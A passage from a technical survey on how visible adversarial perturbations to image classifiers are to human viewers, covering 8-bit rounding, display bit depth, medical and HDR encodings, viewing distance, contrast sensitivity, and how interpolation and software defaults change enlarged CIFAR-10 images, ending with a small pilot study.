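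Other researchers include the rounding in the attack. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) found that rounding after every step works better than rounding once at the end, because later steps can compensate for the damage. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, use the gradient to choose which way to round each value, so that images made against one network keep their effect on others. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2022), in *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains*, extended their method to JPEG files and report no extra distortion.

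Saving an image at 8 bits can remove the perturbation even at larger budgets. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes 120,000 attacks at 8/255 on models that take both images and text. After saving at 8 bits, 7,370 of the images, or 6.1%, were identical to the originals. In 328 of these, the search had found nothing usable and returned the clean image. In the other 7,042, the attack had changed the image by so little that rounding removed the change. If a study showed people all 120,000 pairs and reported how often they noticed a difference, that rate would include the identical pairs.

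Some researchers reject the whole-number requirement. A 2017 competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference let attackers feed decimal values straight into the network. Bonnet and colleagues reply that a real attacker has to upload a file in a format the platform accepts, and that a defender could block most decimal-valued attacks by checking whether the input values are whole numbers. They also point out that printing an adversarial image in a paper rounds its values, so the picture a reader sees may no longer fool the classifier.

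### What a panel does with one code value

An 8-bit file can store a perturbation made by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one code value. Carlini and Wagner report that such a perturbation, which they say is impossible to detect visually, was enough to give an ImageNet photograph any label they chose. On average, though, the change they needed was about 1 code value for the easiest target label, 1.5 for an average one and 2.6 for the hardest.

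A change of one code value is probably invisible as fine noise on a photograph, but it can be visible in other images. At mid-grey, it changes the light by about 1.7%. Broad bands alternating between 128 and 129 have a Michelson contrast of about 0.8%, which people can detect in good light. This is also why smooth skies in 8-bit pictures sometimes show faint steps.

The panel can also alter the step. An 8-bit panel has one level for each code value, so it preserves the change unless something else in the computer adjusts the colours first. For example, if a night mode halves the blue light using an 8-bit table, the 256 blue code values map to only about 189 levels, and roughly one in four single-step changes in blue disappears.

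A 6-bit panel has 64 levels per channel, each four code values apart. Without correction, 128, 129, 130 and 131 would look the same, while 127 would be a full panel level darker. A perturbation of one code value would vanish at most pixels and be four times too large at the others, much as happens when a file rounds its values.

Manufacturers work around this with dithering, which mixes neighbouring levels in time or space. To show code value 129, the panel displays level 32 in three frames out of four and level 33 in the fourth. Neighbouring pixels show level 33 in different frames so that no area flickers as a whole. The eye averages the frames, which preserves the change of one code value. The simplest version cannot go above the top level, so code values 252 to 255 look identical. This leaves 253 shades per channel, which is why some specifications list "16.2 million colours" instead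 of the 16.7 million of a full 8 bits.

A 10-bit panel has 1,024 levels, about four for every 8-bit code value. An ordinary 8-bit picture looks no finer on it, because the file has no values between, for example, 128 and 129. The extra levels allow colour adjustments without having to merge neighbouring values. If a program sends the attack's decimal values directly to the screen, a change of 0.4 code values, which rounding would erase in an 8-bit file, becomes a change of two panel levels. Some monitors sold as 10-bit are 8-bit panels that use dithering to make the steps in between.

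A panel with fewer levels may not protect a classifier that receives its images from a camera pointed at the screen. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tests a defence that reduces an image to a few levels per channel before classification and passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. The perturbation survived at 20 levels, which are about 13 code values apart, but at 3 levels the classifier got all six of the examples shown right. Even a 6-bit panel has 64 levels per channel, about three times as many as the 20-level version. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), perturbations of up to 4/255 still reduced a model's accuracy to 0% after a camera had photographed the images, although the attack was much weaker than on the digital files.

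### Images with more than 8 bits

Zhu and colleagues list formats that store finer steps, including 16-bit PNG, camera RAW files with 12 or 14 bits, and OpenEXR, which stores decimal numbers. A 16-bit PNG has 257 steps for every 8-bit code value, so it can store a change of 0.4 code values. If a classifier reads all 16 bits but the viewer's software reduces the picture to 8, the classifier receives a perturbation that the screen doesn't show. This is the only case in which a change smaller than one code value can be both invisible and effective.

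Medical scans often have the opposite problem, because the software enlarges small differences. A CT scanner typically stores 12 bits, or 4,096 levels, in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale of X-ray absorption on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. A screen cannot usefully show that whole range at once, so the radiologist picks a window. Values below the window appear black, values above it appear white, and the values in between spread over the screen's full range. With a narrower window, a difference of one stored unit produces a larger difference in brightness on the screen.

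"8/255" is then ambiguous. An attacker who scales the full 12-bit range to 0–1 may change each pixel by 8/255 of 4,095, or 128 HU. An attacker who applies the window first and works on the resulting 8-bit picture may change it by eight code values. These are the results for three typical windows:

| Window | Width | 128 HU on the screen | Eight code values on the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 80 HU | more than the full range from black to white | 2.5 HU |
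| Soft tissue | 400 HU | 82 code values | 12.5 HU |
| Lung | 1,500 HU | 22 code values | 47 HU |

The full-range version would be obvious in a brain window. The windowed version can also become more visible if the radiologist changes the window after the attack. For example, noise of 47 HU amounts to eight code values in the lung window but 30 in the soft-tissue window.

High-dynamic-range video usually encodes its 10-bit signals with a different transfer function, the perceptual quantiser, which covers light from 0 to 10,000 cd/m². On this curve, 45 cd/m², close to the mid-grey of the office monitor, is at about code 440 out of 1,023. A perturbation of 8/255 of the range adds 32 codes, which raises the light to about 62 cd/m². That is an increase of 39%, compared with 14% in an ordinary sRGB image. If the perturbation is instead eight 10-bit codes, the light rises by about 9%.

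OpenEXR files usually store values proportional to light, with no fixed maximum, so a perturbation limit of 8/255 has no definite size until the attacker chooses a reference white. Adding the same amount to every pixel changes shadows proportionally far more than highlights. For example, adding 1 cd/m² makes a patch at 0.1 cd/m² eleven times as bright but a highlight at 1,000 cd/m² only 0.1% brighter.

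## How does viewing distance change what can be seen?

When a viewer steps back from a screen, the luminance of its pixels stays the same, so a perturbation keeps its contrast. But the perturbation spans a smaller angle at the eye, so its spatial frequency, in cycles per degree, increases. This can make it harder or easier to see, depending on how coarse the pattern was at the original distance.

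### Pixels per degree on three screens

Pixels are so narrow compared with the viewing distance that the angle each one spans, 2·arctan(w / 2d), is almost exactly w/d radians, where w is the pixel's width and d the distance. One degree is π/180 radians, so the number of pixels that fit into one degree is

ppd ≈ (π / 180) · d / w ≈ d / (57.3 · w)

with d and w in the same unit. Doubling the distance doubles the ppd. For a screen whose maker gives pixels per inch (ppi), the same formula becomes ppd ≈ 0.00687 × ppi × d, with d in centimetres.

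A 24-inch monitor with 1920 by 1080 pixels is 53.1 cm wide, so each pixel is 0.277 mm wide. From 60 cm, a pixel spans 0.0264 degrees, which gives 38 pixels per degree (ppd). The table compares this monitor with a laptop and a phone at typical distances.

| Screen | Pixel width | Distance | Screen pixels per degree | Finest stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-inch monitor, 1920 × 1080 | 0.277 mm | 60 cm | 38 | 19 cpd |
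| 14-inch laptop, 1920 × 1200 | 0.157 mm | 50 cm | 56 | 28 cpd |
| Phone, 460 ppi | 0.055 mm | 30 cm | 95 | 47 cpd |

The finest stripes are one pixel wide, so each cycle spans two pixels and the cycles per degree are half the ppd. A one-pixel checkerboard is finer, since its diagonal lines are 1.4 times closer together than the stripes.

These figures also depend on viewing distance and image scaling. A 14-inch laptop with 2880 by 1800 pixels reaches 83 ppd at 50 cm, while someone who leans in to 30 cm from the monitor to inspect an image sees only 19 ppd. Web browsers on phones as dense as the one in the table usually spread each image pixel over about three screen pixels in each direction, leaving about 32 image pixels per degree, fewer than on the monitor.

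Using the pixels per degree (ppd) at the centre for the whole screen causes only a small error. Hammou and colleagues instead divide the number of pixel rows by the angle spanned by the screen's full height. For their televisions at 1.1 metres, this gives about 62 ppd, compared with 60 at the centre, because pixels near the edge are further from the eye and seen at a slant.

### The finest pattern the eye can resolve

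The phone's 47 cpd is also the eye's average limit for black-and-white patterns, as measured by Ashraf and colleagues. They released the study as a preprint in October 2024, and *Nature Communications* published it a year later with the same headline figures.

Such an experiment needs to vary the fineness of a pattern smoothly, but a screen can only draw stripes a whole number of pixels wide unless the image is resampled, which alters the pattern. Ashraf and colleagues instead varied the viewing distance, moving a 27-inch 4K monitor along a motorised track between 1.1 and 2.7 metres from the viewer in a dark room. In each trial, the viewer saw a patch of fine stripes in one half-second interval and a plain field in another, and chose the interval with the stripes. A program adjusted the resolution after each answer and estimated the viewer's limit after 30 to 50 trials.

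The median limit was 94 ppd for black-and-white stripes, 89 for red-green and 50 for yellow-violet. Limits varied considerably between people, with 95% of the black-and-white limits falling between 77 and 117 ppd. Most observers were young (average age 25.5), so a broader sample would probably have lower limits.

In the coloured speckle that gradient-sign attacks produce, only the yellow-violet component seems to vanish at half the distance at which the grey part does. Video formats assume that all colour vision is this coarse, but the red-green result suggests that the red-green component stays visible from farther away. On the 56-ppd laptop, the yellow-violet component would already be past the average limit at one pixel per stripe. The red-green figure is somewhat uncertain because Ashraf and colleagues did not match the brightness of the two colours for each observer, so a small remaining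 brightness difference could have helped some people see the stripes.

Sixteen observers also viewed patterns with the same number of pixels per degree (ppd) from nearer and further away, to test whether ppd alone is enough to describe viewing distance. The differences were small and inconsistent. After correction for multiple comparisons, only two observers showed a significant difference, both for yellow-violet patterns. A perturbation at 60 ppd should therefore look much the same on a small, near screen as on a large, distant one, as long as the viewer can focus on the screen. This would not hold for someone who needs reading glasses and views a phone without them.

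### Faint patterns disappear sooner

The 94 ppd limit applies to black-and-white stripes with luminances of 191 and 8.67 cd/m², a Michelson contrast of 91%, which is close to the highest a screen can show. On the 200 cd/m² monitor in the 500-lux office, stripes that alternate between eight code values above and eight below mid-grey have a contrast of only 13%, and stripes at ±4 code values have 6.5%.

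To see how much sooner these disappear, we can use the line that Ashraf and colleagues fitted to their results. For black-and-white patterns at the centre of vision it is

log₁₀ S = 2.135 − 0.0439 · f

where f is the fineness in cycles per degree and S is the sensitivity. At 19 cpd, for example, S is about 20, so stripes need a contrast of 1/20, or 5%. The next table gives the contrast that one-pixel stripes would need on several screens, including a 13-inch iPad Pro, which Ashraf and colleagues put at 65 ppd from 35 cm.

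| Screen and distance | One-pixel stripes | Contrast needed | Visible at ±8 (13%)? | Visible at ±4 (6.5%)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, 60 cm | 19 cpd | 5% | yes | barely |
| Laptop, 50 cm | 28 cpd | 12% | barely | no |
| iPad Pro, 35 cm | 33 cpd | 20% | no | no |
| Monitor, 120 cm | 38 cpd | 34% | no | no |
| Phone, 30 cm | 47 cpd | 89% | no | no |

On the 24-inch monitor, full-contrast stripes would disappear at about 1.5 metres, stripes at ±8 at about 90 cm, and stripes at ±4 at about 70 cm. An ImageNet attack at 4/255 with a pixel-level pattern is therefore close to the limit of visibility for someone sitting at a normal distance from that monitor, but they would see it easily if they leaned in.

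These are rough estimates. Ashraf and colleagues tested each colour at a single contrast, so their measurements determine one point on the line but provide little information about its slope, which depends on the earlier model of contrast sensitivity they started from. Their observers also saw stripes on a plain field, at an average luminance of about 100 cd/m². Mid-grey on the office monitor is darker, at 45 cd/m², and a photograph has its own texture, so the actual distances are probably somewhat shorter.

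Unlike a regular set of stripes, adversarial noise has coarse components as well as fine ones if neighbouring pixels change independently, because some patches happen to contain more raised pixels than lowered ones. Stepping back weakens the coarse components too. Suppose the eye averages the light over a patch a tenth of a degree wide. From 60 cm, that patch covers about 14 pixels of the monitor. Noise of ±8 around mid-grey changes each pixel's light by about 13%, and the average over 14 independent pixels typically varies by 3.4%. From 120 cm, the patch covers about 57 pixels and the average varies by 1.7%. In real attacks, the changes to neighbouring pixels are partly correlated, but distance still hides the noise as long as the correlation extends over only a few pixels.

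### Why coarse patterns can become easier to see

The eye is most sensitive to patterns of a few cycles per degree (cpd), and a coarser pattern moves towards that range as the viewer steps back. For example, soft blotches 64 screen pixels wide repeat every 128 pixels, so on the monitor their frequency is 0.3 cpd from 60 cm and 1.5 cpd from 3 metres. Over the same change in distance, one-pixel stripes go from 19 cpd to 95 cpd, which is too fine for anyone to resolve.

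A few attacks take this into account. Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, compute a single perturbation that fools a classifier on many different photographs. Instead of one limit for all changes, they set separate limits for patterns of different fineness within each block of 8 by 8 pixels. The limits come from a formula for the smallest luminance difference T that a person can detect, which for horizontal and vertical patterns is

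log₁₀ T = log₁₀ T_min + K · (log₁₀ f − log₁₀ f_min)²

Here f_min is the fineness at which the eye is most sensitive, T_min is the smallest detectable difference there, and K sets how quickly sensitivity falls on either side. For the screen Deng and Karam assume, f_min is 5.4 cpd and K is 2.87. They also assume a viewing distance of 60 cm and 80 pixels per inch, which gives 33 ppd. Distance enters the formula only through ppd, so doubling the distance doubles every f.

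The table gives the modelled detection thresholds at 60 cm and the same formula's values at 120 cm, in code values above and below the average.

| Screen pixels per cycle | Fineness at 60 cm | Threshold at 60 cm | Fineness at 120 cm | Threshold at 120 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.1 cpd | 2.2 | 4.1 cpd | 0.7 |
| 8 | 4.1 cpd | 0.7 | 8.3 cpd | 0.8 |
| 4 | 8.3 cpd | 0.8 | 16.5 cpd | 3.2 |
| 2.3 | 14.4 cpd | 2.2 | 28.9 cpd | 22 |

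At 60 cm, the coarsest and finest patterns in the table have the same threshold. At 120 cm, the coarse pattern is detectable at a third of the strength it needed at 60 cm, but the fine one must be ten times stronger. Deng and Karam allow their perturbation twice the 60 cm threshold in each frequency band. At 120 cm, the coarsest part of that perturbation would be at nearly six times its threshold, and the finest part would be at a fifth of its threshold.

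The formula probably exaggerates the gain for coarse patterns. Its sensitivity falls equally steeply on both sides of the peak, whereas measured contrast sensitivity falls more gently towards coarse patterns. Stepping back also shrinks the whole image, and a pattern is harder to detect when it covers a smaller area, which could cancel much of the gain. The thresholds also look too high for an ordinary monitor. Deng and Karam assume that luminance rises linearly with code value, which puts mid-grey at 88 cd/m² on their 175 cd/m² screen. With the sRGB curve, mid-grey would be 38 cd/m², and the same change in code value would produce about twice the contrast.

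### What this means for different attacks

Whether a perturbation's pattern is fine or coarse affects how likely a viewer is to notice it, and from what distance. Deng and Karam tested perturbations confined to different frequency bands on ImageNet. The low-frequency version mainly caused colour artefacts. The middle- and high-frequency versions left faint textures that they could see in close-ups but hardly at normal size, and a combination of these two versions fooled the classifier on 91.7% of images. This combination should be even less visible from farther away, at least in the bands well above the frequency at which the eye is most sensitive. Deng and Karam also say that people easily notice earlier low-frequency attacks even when the perturbation is small, and stepping back would hide those much less.

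Some attacks produce coarse patterns as a side effect. *Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning* (2025) compares methods for keeping AI models from identifying where a photograph was taken, at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. It reports that two of the methods leave faint block-like marks, most noticeable in high-resolution images, because they compute the perturbation at a low resolution and then stretch it to fit. If software stretches a 224-pixel perturbation over a photograph 2,240 pixels wide, each perturbation pixel becomes ten image pixels wide. When the photograph is shown pixel for pixel on the 24-inch monitor, the finest stripes in the perturbation have a frequency of 1.9 cpd from 60 cm and 3.8 cpd from 120 cm. Both are close to the range where the eye is most sensitive, so stepping back from 60 cm to 120 cm doesn't hide the perturbation.

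Other attackers choose smooth patterns. *AirflowAttack* (2026) adds a pattern resembling warm air currents to infrared images taken from above, with a budget of 100 code values. In one reference run, the change averaged 3.4 code values and peaked at 87.6, so it was large only in places. The paper describes it as a weak airflow-like texture. A tester looking for pixel noise up close could miss this smooth plume, while someone viewing the whole image from further away might notice it. Zooming out has a similar effect to stepping back, although the software also averages pixels together.

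### Measurements with viewers at two distances

In the television study by Hammou and colleagues, thirty volunteers made 25,762 comparisons between versions of 16 short videos, degraded by compression, by enlargement from a lower resolution, or by both. Each time, they watched two versions side by side on separate televisions and chose the one closer to the original, which they could display by pressing a key. Comparing videos directly is more sensitive than asking people to rate each one separately. In some sessions one television stood 1.1 metres away and the other 2.2 metres, so viewers compared a near picture with a far one.

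Hammou and colleagues converted the choices into a scale on which a difference of one unit means that 75% of choices favour the better version. The original scores 10, and distortions become noticeable at roughly 9. At low bitrates and resolutions, a dim picture seen from 2.2 metres scored about two units higher than a bright one from 1.1 metres, which corresponds to about 91% of choices. In the dim, distant condition, viewers could hardly tell the original from a 4K video with medium compression, or from one enlarged from 1080p.

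Distance accounted for about 10% of the variation in the scores, and brightness for 1.5%. The rest came from factors such as the amount of compression, the video and the viewers' inconsistency. Distance mattered less when the picture was dim, and brightness mattered less from far away. For one animated clip, holding the quality at 9.5 took 24 megabits per second when the picture was bright and near, and 3 when it was dim and far away.

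Brightness had a small effect partly because of how Hammou and colleagues dimmed the picture. They divided the luminance of the video by eight, but the original highlights were brighter than the televisions could show, so the peak fell only from 700 to 600 cd/m². Distortions in bright areas stayed visible. Viewers also never compared a dim picture with a bright one, because viewers in a pilot had favoured the brighter screen. An earlier experiment by Mikhailiuk and colleagues on compressed still images used 220 and 10 cd/m², with 30 and 60 ppd. When Hammou and colleagues analysed its data, brightness accounted for about 30% of the variation and distance for 11%.

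Adversarial noise with fine detail should show effects in the same direction, since the contrast sensitivity function explains both cases. However, the fitted line above predicts that one-pixel stripes at ±8 disappear at about 57 ppd, so pixel-level noise at 8/255 would be close to invisible at the nearer of the two distances. The compression damage that viewers saw at 60 ppd must therefore have included coarser errors. The 30 to 60 ppd range of the still-image experiment is more relevant to ordinary monitors.

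Compression mostly removes or distorts detail already in the picture, while an attack can add noise to a clear sky, where nothing hides it. Hammou and colleagues warn against applying their results to small screens, bright rooms, shorter distances or low-frequency distortions. The warning about low frequencies matters most here, because coarse adversarial patterns are the ones that may become easier to see from further away.

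Studies of ordinary image noise are a closer match to adversarial perturbations. Hammou and colleagues cite three early experiments on still images, with distortions including noise, blur and JPEG compression, and report that the distortions were less visible at greater distances. They reanalysed one of these experiments, which used 31.5 and 63 pixels per degree, and found that distance accounted for only 3.5% of the variation in ratings. However, its viewers rated pictures separately, which is a less sensitive method.

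### No test with adversarial images

Searches of arXiv and PubMed found no experiment that varied viewing distance or displayed size with adversarial images. Among the closest studies, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) showed every image at 14.2 degrees across, and *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) kept viewers about seven picture heights from the screen. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) varied the perturbation budget instead, asking people to spot perturbations at four levels from 1/255 to 8/255.

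The sliding monitor that Ashraf and colleagues built would suit an experiment on how viewing distance affects the visibility of adversarial perturbations. It changes the number of pixels per degree (ppd) without resampling the image, so the perturbation stays intact. Viewers could compare clean and attacked photographs at 19, 38, 57 and 95 ppd, with fine and coarse perturbations at the same budget. There is not yet any such measurement to check the estimate that pixel-level stripes at ±8 fade at about 90 cm from a 24-inch monitor.

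## What changes when a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image is enlarged on screen?

A CIFAR-10 image shown pixel for pixel on the 24-inch monitor described above is about 9 mm wide. From 60 cm, where one degree covers 38 screen pixels, the image spans 0.85 degrees, less than half the width of a thumb at arm's length. Hardly anyone judges a picture at that size, so the software or the viewer enlarges it, which enlarges the perturbation too.

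A CIFAR-10 image enlarged eight times, to 256 screen pixels wide, spans 6.8 degrees. A 224-by-224 ImageNet crop shown pixel for pixel spans 5.9 degrees, so the two look about the same size. But the CIFAR-10 image consists of 1,024 squares, each 8 screen pixels wide, while the ImageNet crop has 50,176 separate pixels.

| On the monitor, from 60 cm | CIFAR-10, pixel for pixel | CIFAR-10, enlarged 8 times | ImageNet, pixel for pixel |
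|---|---|---|---|
| Width on screen | 9 mm | 71 mm | 62 mm |
| Visual angle | 0.85° | 6.8° | 5.9° |
| Image pixels per degree | 38 | 4.7 | 38 |
| Finest stripes | 19 cpd | 2.4 cpd | 19 cpd |
| Contrast needed to see them | 5% | 0.9% | 5% |
| Contrast at 8/255 | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Contrast at 4/255 | 6.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |

The contrasts at 8/255 and 4/255 are for one-pixel stripes around mid-grey in the 500-lux office. Enlarging the image leaves these contrasts unchanged but lowers the stripes' spatial frequency from 19 cycles per degree (cpd), where the eye is fairly insensitive, to 2.4 cpd, near its peak sensitivity. At the same 8/255 budget, the stripes have 2.6 times the contrast a viewer needs to detect them in the ImageNet picture and about 14 times in the enlarged CIFAR-10 picture.

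That factor of five comes from a line that Ashraf and colleagues fitted near the limit of resolution, and 2.4 cpd is far below the range they tested. Two other rough calculations give similar answers. Deng and Karam's formula gives a threshold at 19 cpd that is 3.2 times the threshold at 2.4 cpd, which is probably an underestimate. The other calculation averages the light over a patch a tenth of a degree wide. In the ImageNet picture, this cuts independent noise of 13% to about 3.4%. In the enlarged CIFAR-10 picture, the patch is only half as wide as one image pixel, so it usually falls inside a single square and the change stays at 13%, nearly four times as much.

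### The usual budgets in this light

Besides being enlarged, CIFAR-10 images usually have a larger perturbation budget than ImageNet images, 8/255 instead of 4/255. At 4/255, one-pixel stripes in the ImageNet picture have only 1.3 times the contrast needed to be visible. The CIFAR-10 budget is twice as large in pixel values, but on this monitor the finest noise is about ten times further above the visibility threshold, or about six times by Deng and Karam's formula.

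Pixel-level noise in the enlarged CIFAR-10 image would have to shrink to about one code value to be as faint as ImageNet noise at 4/255. The viewer could also make the noise fainter by stepping back. At 4.8 metres, each enlarged square spans the same angle as a single screen pixel does at 60 cm, and the whole picture again spans 0.85 degrees. One-pixel stripes at 8/255 fade at about 90 cm when the image is shown pixel for pixel, so they should fade at about 7 metres after an eightfold enlargement.

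Researchers have a reason to set a larger budget for CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet, because small images give attackers fewer values to change. By Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, changing all 150,528 values of an ImageNet crop by 4/255 can shift a linear model's weighted sum about 24 times as far as changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, assuming weights of the same average size. The larger budget keeps the problem interesting, but it allows larger changes in the images whose pixels people see at the largest size.

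These comparisons cover only the finest noise and don't account for the image's own content. In an enlarged CIFAR-10 image, abrupt changes between neighbouring squares can hide a perturbation step of eight code values. A clear sky has few such changes, so the perturbation appears there as a patchwork of slightly different squares.

### How software fills in the new pixels

Enlarging a 32-pixel row to 256 pixels means inventing 224 values. The common methods do it in four steps:

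1. Find where the centre of each new pixel falls on the original grid. With eightfold enlargement, new pixel k is at position (k + 0.5)/8 − 0.5, counting from zero. New pixel 10 is at 0.8125, which is 13/16 of the way from original pixel 0 to original pixel 1.
2. Choose which original pixels contribute. Nearest-neighbour interpolation uses one, bilinear uses two in each direction (four in all), and bicubic uses four in each direction (16 in all).
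3. Multiply each contributing value by a weight that depends only on position, and add up the results. The weights sum to one.
4. Round the result to a whole code value, and clip it to the range from 0 to 255.

Suppose original pixels 0 and 1 hold 100 and 120, and an attack changes them to 108 and 112. For new pixel 10, nearest-neighbour interpolation copies pixel 1, so the value goes from 120 to 112, a change of −8. Bilinear interpolation gives 3/16 × 100 + 13/16 × 120 = 116.25 for the clean image and 3/16 × 108 + 13/16 × 112 = 111.25 for the attacked one, a change of −5. Enlarging the perturbation by itself gives the same change, 3/16 × 8 − 13/16 × 8 = −5.

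This always works because the weights do not depend on the picture. If R stands for the enlargement, x for the clean image and δ for the perturbation, then

R(x + δ) = R(x) + R(δ)

Apart from rounding and clipping, an enlarged adversarial image is the enlarged original plus the enlarged perturbation. Rounding the enlarged original and adversarial images separately can change their difference at a pixel by up to one code value. This error matters for very small perturbation budgets but little at 8/255.

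The rule fails for software that adapts to the picture. Televisions and some photo apps sharpen edges or use a neural network to enlarge images, and how they change the noise depends on what surrounds it. The rule also fails slightly for the few programs that convert code values to light intensities before averaging them.

### What smoothing does to the noise

Nearest-neighbour interpolation keeps every change at full size. It also turns each image pixel into a sharp-edged square, and the edges add finer patterns. Stripes at 8/255 drawn this way have a main pattern at 2.4 cpd and weaker ones at three and five times that frequency, with contrasts of about 5.5% and 3.3%. By Ashraf and colleagues' line, a viewer needs contrasts of about 1.5% and 2.4% to see the weaker patterns, so the edges of the squares should be visible as well as their brightness.

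Bilinear interpolation weakens the noise, and by how much depends on its pattern. Suppose the changes to neighbouring pixels are independent, with an average of zero and a mean square of σ². Along one row, a new pixel at a fraction t of the way between two originals has the change

(1 − t)·a + t·b

where a and b are the changes to the two originals. Because a and b are independent, the cross term averages to zero, and the mean square of the result is

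σ² · [(1 − t)² + t²]

At t = 0 the bracket is 1, because the new pixel copies an original. Halfway, at t = 0.5, it is only 0.5. The new pixels are spread evenly between the originals, so the overall figure is the average of the bracket over t from 0 to 1:

∫ (1 − 2t + 2t²) dt = 1 − 1 + 2/3 = 2/3

In two dimensions, the bilinear weights are the horizontal weights times the vertical ones, so the two factors multiply. The mean square falls to 4/9 of σ², and the root-mean-square size falls to 2/3 of σ. Noise of ±8 code values therefore has a root-mean-square size of about 5.3 after enlargement. With exactly eightfold enlargement, t takes only eight values, from 1/16 to 15/16, and the root-mean-square size falls to 66.4% of σ instead of 66.7%.

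Enlarging the image reduces the typical strength of a random perturbation by a third but leaves its L∞ norm at 8. Wherever four neighbouring pixels all rise by 8, the new pixels between them also rise by 8, and random noise contains many such places.

A perturbation that stays within 8/255 in the file can exceed that limit on screen after bicubic interpolation, which gives the outer pixels small negative weights to make edges look crisper. In the version used by Pillow, the standard Python imaging library, a new pixel halfway between two others in a row is computed from four pixels with weights −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. If those four pixels change by −8, +8, +8 and −8, the new pixel changes by 0.5 + 4.5 + 4.5 + 0.5 = 10. With interpolation along both rows and columns, the largest possible change is 12.5 code values. OpenCV and PyTorch use larger negative weights, which raise the maximum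 to about 15. The typical change still shrinks, to about 81% of its original size for independent noise.

The next table gives the root-mean-square size, in code values, of four ±8 patterns after eightfold enlargement.

| Pattern in the file | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad patches | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Independent noise | 8 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| One-pixel stripes | 8 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
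| One-pixel checkerboard | 8 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

Smoothing hides the finest patterns best and does not hide broad ones. Real attacks fall somewhere between broad patches and independent noise. Even for the finest patterns, smoothing has a small effect compared with the enlargement. In one-pixel stripes, bilinear interpolation reduces the contrast of the main pattern to about 64% of its nearest-neighbour value. Stripes at 8/255 therefore fade from view at about 6 metres instead of about 7.

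### What software does without being asked

Few people choose an interpolation method. The program that displays the image has a default, and the defaults differ.

Web browsers smooth an image when they enlarge it, unless the page sets the CSS property "image-rendering" to "pixelated". The canvas, which scripts use to draw images, also smooths by default. A researcher who displays CIFAR-10 images at 256 pixels on a web page without changing these defaults will normally show people a blurred picture and a weakened perturbation.

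Browsers also size images in CSS pixels, each of which covers more than one screen pixel on a dense screen. Many laptops use two screen pixels per CSS pixel in each direction, and Windows often uses 1.25 or 1.5. On those screens, an ImageNet image shown at "100%" is enlarged. Bilinear smoothing at a factor of two leaves independent noise with 62.5% of its root-mean-square size, so ±8 noise falls to 5. At 1.25 it leaves 66%. An image that a researcher describes as shown at its original size can therefore lose more than a third of its pixel noise on a dense laptop screen and none on an older monitor with one screen pixel per CSS pixel.

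Matplotlib, the plotting library behind many figures in machine-learning papers, smoothed images with bilinear interpolation until version 2.0 in 2017. Recent versions use nearest-neighbour interpolation, which shows each pixel as a hard-edged square, when an image is drawn at more than three times its original size, or at exactly one or two times. Otherwise they smooth it. At the default figure size, a single CIFAR-10 image is about 370 pixels high, nearly 12 times the original, so its pixels appear as squares. In a five-by-five grid, each image is just under 64 pixels high, less than twice the original, so Matplotlib smooths it. The same perturbation can therefore look coarse and obvious in one figure and faint in another made with the same function.

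At high zoom, image editors generally show each pixel as a hard-edged square so that people can work on single pixels, while photo viewers tend to smooth the image. Each image in a PDF can carry a flag that requests smoothing. The flag is off by default, but PDF viewers don't always follow it, and some smooth small images anyway, so two readers of the same paper can see different amounts of noise in the same figure.

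Figures in papers also distort the comparison between datasets. In a row of ten CIFAR-10 images across a page, each image is about 0.6 inches wide, or 58 pixels on the monitor at normal zoom, which puts its finest stripes at about 10 cycles per degree. An ImageNet image printed 1.5 inches wide has only about 144 screen pixels to show its 224 image pixels, so the viewer's program has to shrink it. If the program averages, each screen pixel blends about 2.4 image pixels, and independent noise drops to about 64% of its original amplitude. If the program skips pixels instead, the noise keeps its full amplitude. A reader can recover the lost noise by zooming in, as long as the file contains the full image, but many readers will judge the image at the size on the page.

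### How studies with CIFAR-10 showed their images

Borji (2026) reports the enlargement used in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, released in July, and the reason for it. The paper reverses the usual attack by requiring the perturbation to be larger than a minimum size and the classifier to keep its original, correct answer. To find out whether people could still recognise such images, Borji built a web page on which participants pick a category or press a "cannot tell" button.

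The page shows every image at 256 by 256 pixels with nearest-neighbour interpolation, whether it is a 28-by-28 MNIST digit or a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 photograph. Borji does this because differences in displayed size, or smoothing that changes how recognisable an image is, could be mistaken for effects of the perturbation. The rule is sensible for comparing perturbation sizes because it leaves the noise at full strength. The magnification still differs slightly, at 9.1 times for MNIST digits and 8 times for CIFAR-10 images. Because 9.1 is not a whole number, some digit pixels become 9 screen pixels wide and others 10.

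The number of pixels also doesn't determine the visual angle. If the page uses CSS pixels, as web pages normally do, the image spans 6.8 degrees on the 24-inch monitor and about 8 degrees on a phone at 30 cm. The difference is modest because browser makers size the CSS pixel for the usual viewing distance. It would be much larger if viewers chose their own distances, and Borji does not report viewing distances.

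Five people took part in the pilot, which used only CIFAR-10 images. They made 260 judgements, including those on a random-noise control. The perturbation sizes are L2 norms on the 0 to 1 scale. Dividing by the square root of 3,072 and multiplying by 255 converts them to the typical change per code value.

| Minimum L2 size | Typical change (code values) | People correct | "Cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
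| 0 (clean) | 0 | 85% | 7% |
| 1 | 5 | 88% | 6% |
| 2.5 | 12 | 88% | 0% |
| 5 | 23 | 63% | 11% |
| 8 | 37 | 37% | 37% |
| 12 | 55 | 9% | 78% |
| 16 | 74 | 8% | 83% |

The ResNet-18 classifier labelled every image correctly at every size. Each row with a perturbation is based on only 12 to 23 judgements, so the middle rows are uncertain, but the drop at the bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance.

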